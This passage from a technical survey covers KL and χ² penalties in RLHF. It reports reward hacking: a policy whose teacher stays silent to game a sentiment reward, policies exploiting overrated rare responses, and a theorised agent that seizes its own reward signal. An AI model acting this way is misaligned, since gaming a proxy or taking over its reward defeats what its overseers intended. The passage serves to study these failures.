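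Rewards from sources other than a learned model may also have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits are known to be heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would make the agent safer in this respect, but would also stop the agent from taking very large gains and losses into account.

### A reference model that only imitates

Cohen and colleagues look for the source of the failure in the reference model. Developers usually trust the people whose writing trained this model and use the model as a substitute for them, so the penalty measures the policy's distance from the model rather than from those people.

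KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the reference model, and the reference close to a trusted person, while the policy is far from that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action, and a reference model that learned from them takes it 1% of the time. The reference is a very good imitation, because KL(person ‖ reference) is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the policy is identical to the reference, KL(policy ‖ reference) is zero, but KL(policy ‖ person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

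The problem arises because training the reference model to imitate people reduces the divergence in the direction KL(person ‖ model), which hardly changes when the model gives a little probability to things people never do. The policy can then make those things much more likely. If the reference model gives a harmful action a probability of 1%, a policy that always takes that action has a divergence of only log 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the reference model.

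### Why a good imitator must leave the door open

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator called a Solomonoff inductor. It assigns every computer program that could predict the demonstrators' behavior a prior weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. It then updates the weights as data arrives. It cannot be run in practice, but it serves as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

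For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, and any event E that has not yet happened, there is a second program that predicts the same behavior until E happens and then predicts that the demonstrators will pursue high reward. The second program is longer only by the code needed to recognize E, compute the reward and search for a high-scoring plan. Both programs have predicted every past action equally well, so past data cannot change their relative weights.

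When E happens, the imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behavior at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability a pure reward-seeker would give it, where Δ is the length of the extra code in bits. A policy can copy the reference model with zero divergence until E happens, then switch to reward-seeking with a total divergence of at most Δ log 2 nats, or about 0.69 nats per bit (the paper gives a looser bound of 1.44 nats per bit). This bound covers everything the policy does afterward. If the extra code took 1,000 bits, the policy could pursue high reward for a million tokens with an average divergence of at most about 0.0007 nats per token.

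More data barely helps. It raises Δ by making the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex, but Δ grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting road conditions absent from their enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a nearly optimal policy exists at low divergence. This is alarming only if nearly optimal policies are bad, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work. Their example is an agent that takes control of its own reward signal and sets it to the maximum. They also assume that the agent is clever enough to find that strategy, which the proof does not establish.

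### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in a real model, the researchers set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without preference fine-tuning, wrote the student's lines and was also the teacher's reference model. The teacher's policy was a small trainable layer on top of Mixtral. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each conversation was 256 tokens long.

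The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token penalty, but they could not find a workable β. The policy either learned nothing or found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation, and trained it with PPO. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its policy got much less reward than the others.

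With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so two empty replies earn as much as one delighted reply and take up far less space. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, even Mixtral would likely have continued the transcript with silence, so each further silence added almost no KL. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of its budget on the same approach and had moderate success.

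GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7%. It judged the 10-nat policy's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 82.3%.

If a behavior occurs in one of every 22,026 conversations, a policy that always behaves that way has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the distribution of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to a student's remarks. If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from the people in the training data while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. The same thing happens in the coin example, but here it depends on a guess about the data that they did not check.

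Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget the same. Although the policy then had fewer nats per token, empty replies were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. They therefore recommend considering the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. Their result also counts against setting the budget in proportion to length, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar do, because a one-time switch in behavior adds no more divergence in a longer text.

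In their experiment, the researchers did not verify their theory's claim that nearly reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe. Silence is simple, but not because it maximizes the reward. Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator, and they consider today's models and training methods too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

The experiment also provides little evidence about errors in a reward model. A neutral score for an empty reply is reasonable. The problem is that adding up the scores rewards the teacher for getting through many exchanges. The experiment does show that a KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats, far less than many PPO runs use, can be enough for a lasting change in behavior.

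Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which would keep a set of plausible hypotheses about a trusted person and give each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. If one hypothesis is that the person never takes a harmful action, that action gets a probability of zero, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can take it. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the trusted person stays in the set, a policy that stays within a given KL limit from the imitator also stays within that limit from the person. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model, and it might have to ask for help constantly in unfamiliar situations.

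### Two different places for the error

In the earlier example from offline reinforcement learning, a value network estimated 9 for an action worth 1, and a penalty with β = 2 kept the policy from taking it. Kwa and colleagues' argument is about the size of such errors. If the network had estimated 1,000, the penalty would have needed a β of more than 255, and the best policy would then hardly distinguish the two logged actions worth 3 and 4. Extrapolation error makes overestimates likely on unfamiliar actions, but the penalty fails completely only if the size of the overestimates grows faster than their rarity can offset. An extreme score would do the same damage even on a kind of answer that the reward data covered.

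Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns the imitation model in that example, which gave the third action a probability of 0.01 although nobody had ever taken it. The model extrapolated that number from the recorded actions, and the number determined the size of the penalty. Preference fine-tuning has the same weakness, since the reference model must assign probabilities to answers in situations that its training data never included. A perfectly accurate reward model would not correct those probabilities, although it would remove the false scores that the policy could exploit.

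## Would a different constraint work better?

Offline learning theory supports a penalty that grows much faster than KL when a policy makes rare responses common. In small language-model experiments, such penalties have made training less sensitive to a badly chosen β but have hardly raised the best quality it reaches. The penalties also become extremely large for long answers. Some researchers argue for correcting the reward instead of tightening the constraint.

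### KL and χ² on one rare response

Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model writes once in a million samples, and shrinks its other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.01 × log 10,000 + 0.99 × log 0.99, or about 0.08 nats. The χ² divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x) − 1,

which is about 100 for this policy, because 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100 and the other terms nearly cancel. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's responses, while χ² averages the ratio itself, which is 10,000 for the rare response.

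The ratio determines how accurately we can evaluate a policy from the data. Suppose we estimate the policy's average reward from the reference model's responses, using importance weighting to count each response π/π_ref times. The weights average 1, and their variance is exactly χ². With 10,000 samples, there is a 99% chance that the rare response never appears, and if it does, each occurrence counts 10,000 times. Even if every reward were 1, the estimate would have a standard error of √(100/10,000), or 0.1.

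A reward model has the same problem. Let ε be the typical size of its error on the reference model's responses, measured as the square root of the mean squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the policy's responses is at most

ε √(1 + χ²).

If the model scores the rare response 100 points too high and makes no other errors, ε is only 0.1. The average error under the policy is 0.01 × 100 = 1, almost exactly the bound. If the score were 10,000 points too high, the average error would be 100, but the KL divergence would still be 0.08 nats.

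In the heavy-tailed example of Kwa and colleagues that defeated the KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence falls toward zero as the threshold rises, but its χ² divergence stays at about 100. A cap on χ² limits the gain in proxy reward to √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. The cap therefore works for some heavy-tailed rewards, but not for the one in this example, whose variance is infinite.

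### Coverage and pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, coverage means how well the data represent the behavior of a given policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) measures it with a coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the policy's responses, which equals 1 + χ². The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability p has a coefficient of 1/p. In the four-summary example, the coefficient is therefore 3.6 for a policy that always gives the good summary and 10,000 for one that always gives the glitch.

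A learner that relies on all-policy concentrability needs data in proportion to the coefficient of the worst-covered policy it might choose. To match the policy that always gives the good summary, it may need enough data to rule out the glitch. A learner that relies on single-policy concentrability needs data in proportion to the coefficient of the policy it is meant to match, which here is 3.6 instead of 10,000. It also ends up not much worse than the reference model, since the reference is one of the policies it can match.

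Pessimism achieves this by choosing the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest. Suppose the estimated value of every policy π is within u(π) of its true value. A learner that maximizes the estimate minus u(π) picks a policy whose true value is at least the target's estimate minus u(target). That is at least the target's true value minus 2u(target), so the guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about the target. A learner that maximizes the plain estimate has no such guarantee, because it may choose a policy whose estimate is mostly error.

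A χ² penalty can act as the uncertainty u(π). The error bound above grows like ε√χ² and the penalty grows like βχ², so the bound exceeds the penalty by at most ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. No multiple of the KL divergence has this property, because KL can stay near zero while the error bound grows.

### χ² preference optimization

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a method for preference data. They start from the objective

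E[r(x, y)] − β [½ χ²(π ‖ π_ref) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

Many theorists, including this team, build the factor of ½ into their definition of χ² divergence, so their figure for the opening example would be 50. Under a pure χ² penalty, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy's probabilities. The KL term is there to prevent this.

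Writing z for π/π_ref, the same derivative argument as in the second section shows that the best policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

DPO's corresponding formula has only β log z. The new method, χ² preference optimization (χPO), therefore replaces log z with z + log z in the DPO loss, a one-line change. It also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards to a fixed range.

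If rewards span a range R, the KL-penalized policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). With the extra z, the new policy can multiply it only by a factor of order 1 + R/β. The exact solutions for the four-summary example are as follows.

| | Reference | KL, β = 1 | χ² + KL, β = 1 | χ² + KL, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 36.7% | 58.2% | 22.9% |
| Good | 28% | 39.9% | 37.8% | 65.9% |
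| Padded | 1.99% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 11.0% |
| Glitch | 0.01% | 15.6% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

The same β can constrain the policy more under one penalty than under another, so the fair comparison is between the best results each penalty achieves. No β gives the KL-penalized policy a gold reward above 0.31. However, the example favors χ² because the reward model's worst error is on the rarest response. The padded summary, which the reward model also overrates, becomes more than five times as common in the last column.

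### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues proved that, with n comparisons and a suitable β, their policy falls short of any target policy by at most roughly

V e^(2R) √(C log(number of candidate policies) / n),

where C is the target's coverage coefficient and V limits the size of the implicit rewards. The bound has the single-policy form, since no other policy's coverage appears in it.

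The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the reference model generated both responses in every pair, that the network can represent the best policy, and that the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most V. The best β depends on the target's coverage C, which nobody knows in advance. Setting β without knowing C gives a bound proportional to C instead of √C.

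The bound's absolute size is of little use, since e^(2R) is nearly nine million for a reward range of 8. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which comparing two responses with very different rewards almost always has the same outcome and so provides little information. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

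The loss also retains a weakness of DPO. In the earlier example of two policies with the same DPO loss, policy B had made both responses in the pair very unlikely. When z is small, z + log z is almost the same as log z, so policy B's loss is almost the same as under DPO. The new loss favors policy A more clearly than DPO does, but it does not directly penalize policy B for the responses to which its probability has moved. The proof excludes extreme cases by limiting the implicit rewards of all responses, including those that nobody compared.

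### Why KL and a supervised loss fall short

The team's illustration has one prompt and four responses. With n comparisons in the data, the reference model gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner may then guess wrong and give a score of 1 to the rare response whose reward is 0.

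When n = 1,000 and β is 0.072, the KL-penalized policy gives the wrongly favored response as much probability as the safe one, and at smaller values of β it gives it more. Larger values leave some probability on the common worthless response. The best β, about 0.14, loses 0.03 of reward relative to always giving the safe response, while the smallest loss under the mixed χ² penalty is about 0.003. Choosing β carefully therefore limits the damage from KL in this simple case, so the paper uses a more elaborate construction to show that no choice of β is good enough.

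Several other theorists had tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a supervised loss, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to the responses in the data. Their guarantees assume that the set of candidate policies is convex, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two candidates gives another candidate. Neural networks with fixed architectures do not have this property. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with the supervised loss also fails on their construction.

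The χPO experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
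| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The best results of χPO and DPO are indistinguishable, given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's performance drops much less than DPO's when β is too small or training is too long, though its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by more than 8 points between one pass and four. The χPO policies also stayed closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β. Part of the gap may therefore exist only because χPO is the stronger penalty at a given β, and DPO with a larger β might have closed some of it.

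### When a correlation breaks

*Correlated Proxies*, the source of the earlier example of cars stopped on highway on-ramps, arrives at χ² from a definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy r-correlated if the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of r > 0 over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less gold reward than the base policy. This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the gold reward, and does not count mediocre results that still beat the base policy as reward hacking.

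The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on gold reward. Measure each reward's gain over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gold gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

The proof splits the standardized proxy into r times the standardized gold reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz argument limits its average under any other policy to √((1 − r²) χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

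In the four-summary example, r is 0.62. With the χ² + KL penalty at β = 1, the bound guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.045, and the true gain is 0.076. With the KL penalty alone at the same β, the χ² divergence is about 240, so the bound allows a very large loss. A developer could use the bound as a safety check, but would need gold ratings of the reference model's responses to estimate r. A response too rare to sample would not be rated, so a large error on it would go undetected.

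The bound can also be too conservative. For every r, the researchers construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Maximizing the bound in such a problem prevents reward hacking, but it also prevents the improvement.

### Trajectories instead of single actions

The χ² divergence in this theorem compares policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning compares only which actions the policies choose in each situation.

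A simulation of blood glucose control shows the difference. The proxy includes the cost of insulin, so a policy can learn to give slightly less of it at each step. Each dose looks much like the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on doses stays small as this happens, while a penalty on occupancy grows. The researchers prove that a broad family of penalties on action probabilities alone cannot rule out reward hacking. For any penalty in this family, there is some environment where a policy raises the penalized objective but earns less gold reward than the base policy.

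Nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly in a large environment, so the researchers train a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's behavior from the base policy's. They then convert its output into an estimated probability ratio. The table shows median gold rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

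| | Traffic | Pandemic control | Glucose | Chat model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

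In the glucose simulation, moving the penalty from actions to occupancy made far more difference than switching from KL to χ². On pandemic control, policies trained with penalties on actions performed about as well as the base policy. Moving the KL penalty to occupancy gained 0.47, and then replacing KL with χ² gained another 0.56. But in a variant that tracked only situations and not actions, KL did better than χ² on pandemic control (−10.24 versus −10.68).

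For a chat model that gives one answer to one prompt, the whole answer is the action, so a penalty on actions and a penalty on occupancy are the same. In that setting, the χ² penalty gained 0.57 over the base policy and the KL penalty gained 0.44. The 0.13 difference is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27. The distinction between actions and occupancy may matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their next situation depends on more than the model's own text.

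### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition but ask a different question. Many gold rewards have a correlation of r with a given proxy, so they train the policy to do as well as possible against the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula. With the gain p in proxy reward measured in standard deviations, the policy maximizes

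r p − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

Subtracting p² is the main improvement. Part of the policy's movement away from the reference raises the proxy, and the correlation already accounts for that part's effect on gold reward. Only the rest exposes the policy to an unfavorable gold reward. In the four-summary example, the guaranteed gain for the χ² + KL policy at β = 1 rises from 0.045 to 0.074, almost equal to the true gain of 0.076.

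Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's discriminator received too few updates per round of training. As a result, it underestimated large probability ratios, and the policy still visited situations the base policy never reached. More discriminator training greatly reduced these visits and improved the method's worst-case results. Their bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data.

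In the same five environments, the new method had the best worst-case reward and stayed competitive on gold reward. Its worst-case advantage comes partly from training on the quantity that the test measures. A more independent test sampled 1,000 possible reward functions for the traffic and pandemic simulations at each of several correlations. The method had the highest average reward and lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The researchers chose r by worst-case return, which doesn't require the gold reward. The earlier study had tuned its penalty using gold reward, which a developer would not have.

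### Correcting the reward instead

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects to the whole approach because a policy kept within a small KL distance of the reference still maximizes a faulty proxy. The paper makes this argument about KL, but it applies in part to χ² too, since no penalty on distance changes how the reward model ranks two equally common responses.

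The proposed alternative assumes that the true scores for a prompt may differ from the proxy's by a total of δ, summed over all responses. The policy minimizes its worst-case regret, which is the gap between its reward and that of the best policy under the same plausible scores. Standard robust optimization instead maximizes the worst-case reward, which equals the policy's proxy reward minus δ times its largest probability for any one response. This penalty is the same whether or not the proxy ranks that response first, so the policy can spread its probability more widely than a correct ranking warrants.

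In the worst case, the adversary adds the whole budget δ to the response that maximizes its score minus δ times the policy's current probability of giving it. A policy can therefore reduce its regret by giving some probability to each strong competitor. In training, this becomes a reward bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. The budget also grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference, because reward errors are expected to grow with distance.

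The theoretical solution doesn't use a reference model, which is a serious weakness when errors fall on rare responses. In the four-summary example, the reward model's errors add up to 16, 13 of them on the glitch. With δ set to exactly 16, the regret-minimizing policy gives the glitch 81% of its probability. The formula assumes every score is equally uncertain, so it doesn't discount the glitch's score more than the others. The practical algorithm behaves differently because it starts from the reference model and limits each update.

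The researchers tested the algorithm on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with a second, larger reward model as the gold standard. They reported each method's peak gold reward, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Regret correction | 1.43 | 32 |
| GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt | 1.27 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27 |
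| BSPO, the support-based method described earlier | 0.96 | 42 |
| Average of several reward models | 0.94 | 33 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33 |

The comparison doesn't show whether correcting the reward works better than a KL penalty, because none of the baselines used one. A simpler version of the correction that gave the bonus to a single sampled response reached 1.17, below plain GRPO. The paper observes that all the methods can get worse after drifting too far from the initial model. Its theoretical comparison of regret with worst-case reward considers only policies within a limited distance of that model, so even its own case for correcting the reward includes a constraint on distance.

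The correction also adds no information about which scores are wrong, as new labels would.

### What a stronger penalty costs

The main obstacle for χ² is the length of realistic answers. KL adds up over tokens, while 1 + χ² multiplies. In the earlier example, where the policy differs from the reference by a KL of 0.01 nats per token, χ² is about 0.02 per token. The table shows the totals, assuming the per-token difference does not depend on the earlier text.

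| Answer length | KL, nats | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 tokens | 10 | about 400 million |

χ² is never smaller than e^KL − 1. The smallest KL distance at which any method peaked in the regret experiments was 27 nats, where χ² is at least 500 billion. The error bound ε√(1 + χ²) then allows errors more than 700,000 times as large as those on the reference model's answers. The guarantees are therefore uninformative at the distances ordinary training covers, even where the policies improved in practice.

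A trainer can't measure the χ² divergence over whole responses either. It depends on the average ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and that average comes mostly from responses too rare to appear in a batch, so a sample usually gives too low a figure. Summing the χ² divergence of each token would be stable, but the theorems use the divergence over whole responses. χPO doesn't need to estimate the divergence. It uses only the ratios for the two responses in each pair, and clipping limits the effect of extreme ratios.

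A χ² penalty also holds back rare responses that are good. Suppose a useful kind of answer makes up one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers and scores 8 points above the rest. Under the KL penalty, a β of about 0.9 is small enough to make it half of all answers. Under the χ² + KL penalty, β must fall to around 0.001 or 0.002, which leaves almost no restraint on moderately rare mistakes. The χ² + KL penalty suits training that refines what a model already does fairly often, and is least suitable for making a rare skill routine.

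## How is the penalty used in practice, and what happens without it?

Developers who train on a learned reward usually keep a small, fixed penalty. Many who train on answers that a program can check have dropped it since 2025, often with equal or better results. The claim about unreliable reward scores predicts this difference, but some runs without a penalty collapsed or lost skills for reasons unrelated to a reward model.

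### Where the penalty enters an update

During training, the policy generates a batch of responses, and the trainer computes each token's log-probability under both the policy and the reference model. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the difference in log-probability is log 2.5, or 0.92. PPO multiplies this difference by β and subtracts it from the token's reward. GRPO, the variant of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt, adds a penalty term to the loss instead of changing the reward.

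Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, showed that these two placements can push the policy in different directions. Their derivation treats a whole response as one action. Let ∇ log π be the change in the weights that makes a sampled response more likely. Differentiating the KL divergence gives

E[(log(π/π_ref) + 1) ∇ log π].

The 1 in the gradient of the KL penalty has no effect on average, because probabilities sum to 1 and so ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The coefficient on ∇ log π is therefore log(π/π_ref). A policy update multiplies ∇ log π by the reward, so subtracting the log-ratio from the reward applies the penalty with this coefficient.

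If the trainer puts the same log-ratio in the loss and differentiates it, only ∇ log π remains, with a coefficient of 1, because the reference model's term does not depend on the weights. The penalty then adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model. Other expressions do work as losses, and the table compares their coefficients for a response that is 1,000 times more or less likely under the policy than under the reference model.

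| Form of the penalty | Coefficient on ∇ log π | 1,000 times more likely | 1,000 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward (PPO) | log(π/π_ref) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| Log-ratio as a loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the squared log-ratio as a loss | log(π/π_ref) | 6.9 | −6.9 |
| π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) as a loss (GRPO) | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.999 | −999 |

GRPO's expression gives a low-noise estimate of the divergence when the two models are close. As a loss, it does little to reduce the probability of a response that the policy has come to favor far too much. Liu and colleagues call it a first-order approximation of the correct penalty. Averaged over the policy's samples, its gradient, (1 − π_ref/π) ∇ log π, exactly equals the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). That divergence did little to hold back the glitch in the four-summary example. The extrapolation argument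 calls for protection against overrated rare responses, but GRPO's version protects against them only weakly.

Liu and colleagues tested the first three forms of loss on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with β = 0.5. Training with the plain log-ratio as a loss looked almost the same as training with no penalty. The squared form kept the policy closer to the reference than GRPO's form did, and its rewards were steadier. Both the squared form and GRPO's form lowered the reward relative to the run without a penalty.

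The squared loss matches PPO's penalty only when both apply to whole responses. When a trainer applies them token by token, a penalty in the reward also counts against the earlier tokens that led to the departure from the reference model, while a loss on each token penalizes only that token. So only the reward penalty discourages an opening word because it tends to lead to a glitch. Many trainers also make several updates from one batch, after which the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. Importance weights would correct the loss for this, but most implementations omit them.

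Moving the penalty into GRPO's reward causes another problem, because GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. If answers to a prompt pass a yes-or-no check with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that the penalty's weight is then multiplied by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time.

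### Choosing β

Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusted β after each update to steer the KL divergence toward a target. It computed the error e = (KL − target)/target, limited e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1e. A run that stayed at twice its target KL therefore needed 35 updates to double β.

Few trainers now adjust β during training. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that developers have gone back to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, no penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct code uses a fixed β of 0.05. *REBEL* (2024) also used 0.05 for PPO and two simpler algorithms when training models to summarize Reddit posts. Work on checkable rewards tends to use values between 0.0001 and 0.005.

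These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards, but they are small. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds under the optimal policy by e²⁰, or about 485 million. A penalty this small would barely limit where training ended if it ran to completion. In practice it slows the policy's drift, and the result depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

### The reference penalty and the limit on each update

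PPO and its relatives also limit how far the policy moves in one round of training. PPO compares each token's probability with its probability under π_t, the version of the policy that generated the current batch. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removes the incentive to push it further. This keeps updates stable but doesn't limit how far the policy moves over many rounds. A token whose probability starts at 0.01% and grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of 50 rounds ends at 91%, with every round inside the range. A penalty toward π_ref would keep growing in every round.

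Papers sometimes use "KL penalty" both for a penalty on distance from a reference model and for one on distance from the policy that generated the samples. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed on a sparse-reward task without its KL term (β = 0.04). That term measured distance from the sampling policy, and the models were trained from scratch, so there was no reference model. The collapse is evidence for limiting updates, but it doesn't show whether staying near a starting point helps.

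He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints increasingly conflict. As π_t moves away from π_ref, fewer and fewer policies are close to both. They replace the two restraints with one objective,

E[A] − β [α KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π ‖ π_t)],

where A is a response's reward minus the average for its prompt, and α divides the penalty between the two models. This equals a single KL penalty toward a blend of them, proportional to π_ref^α π_t^(1−α). The exact solution for one round is

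π_(t+1) ∝ π_ref^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β).

If the rounds continued until π_(t+1) equaled π_t, the formula would reduce to π ∝ π_ref exp(r/(αβ)). This is the optimal policy for an ordinary reference penalty with coefficient αβ, or 0.005 at α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The blend therefore relaxes the reference penalty gradually instead of removing it. The match is only approximate in practice because the method rescales the rewards in each batch. At α = 0 the policy has no such fixed point. In that setting, He and colleagues saw needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached the end-of-response marker.

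On helpfulness prompts, a language model judge preferred PPO's answers to the starting model's 80.9% of the time. Adding both KL terms to PPO raised this to 88.4%, and adding clipping as well raised it to 90.4%. The full method replaces PPO with supervised training on the policy's own samples, weighted by (π_ref/π_t)^α exp(A/β). Its average win rate over three tasks was 92.4%, against 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead over GRPO came from summarization, where the win rates were 98.3% and 83.0%, while the two methods tied on harmlessness. The advantage was smaller with a reward model trained on human ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, the full method beat the starting model 54.2% of the time, and the next best method did so 52.3% of the time.

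### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing a model's final answer with the known one. This avoids using a learned reward model, which can be unreliable on responses unlike its training data. A correct answer earns the full reward even if the reference model was very unlikely to produce it. If the penalty's main purpose is to limit the effect of a reward model's errors, it should be unnecessary here.

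*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) compared two kinds of reward on a toy task in which a model must combine N numbers to reach a target K. PPO without a KL penalty improved steadily when the reward came from checking the answer directly. With a learned reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below its baseline, as the policy wrote responses unlike any the reward model had seen. A strong penalty held back learning, and a weak one did not prevent the decline.

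Reasoning models then provided larger tests. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning, kept clipping but dropped the reference penalty. Its success can't be credited to that choice alone, because DAPO also made four other changes to GRPO, which *UloRL* (2025) lists. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) isolated the penalty's effect by comparing 7-billion-parameter models trained with the penalty in the reward, in the loss, and in neither. The model trained without any penalty had the best average benchmark scores, the most stable training and the greatest growth in response length. These models improve partly by reasoning for longer, which a penalty toward a model that answers briefly discourages. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with the same penalty-free method scored 48.1, 92.2 and 55.5 on three reasoning benchmarks, slightly above the 47.0, 91.6 and 55.0 of a DeepSeek model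 of the same size.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) shows the penalty undoing progress. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell rapidly toward zero, and the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that accuracy on competition mathematics leveled off. A likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, while the penalty still pulls the model toward the reference on every prompt.

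The penalty does not always hurt results. According to the survey, the Light-R1 and Logic-RL projects kept it and still reported substantial gains. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found only a small difference between training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty.

### Resetting the reference

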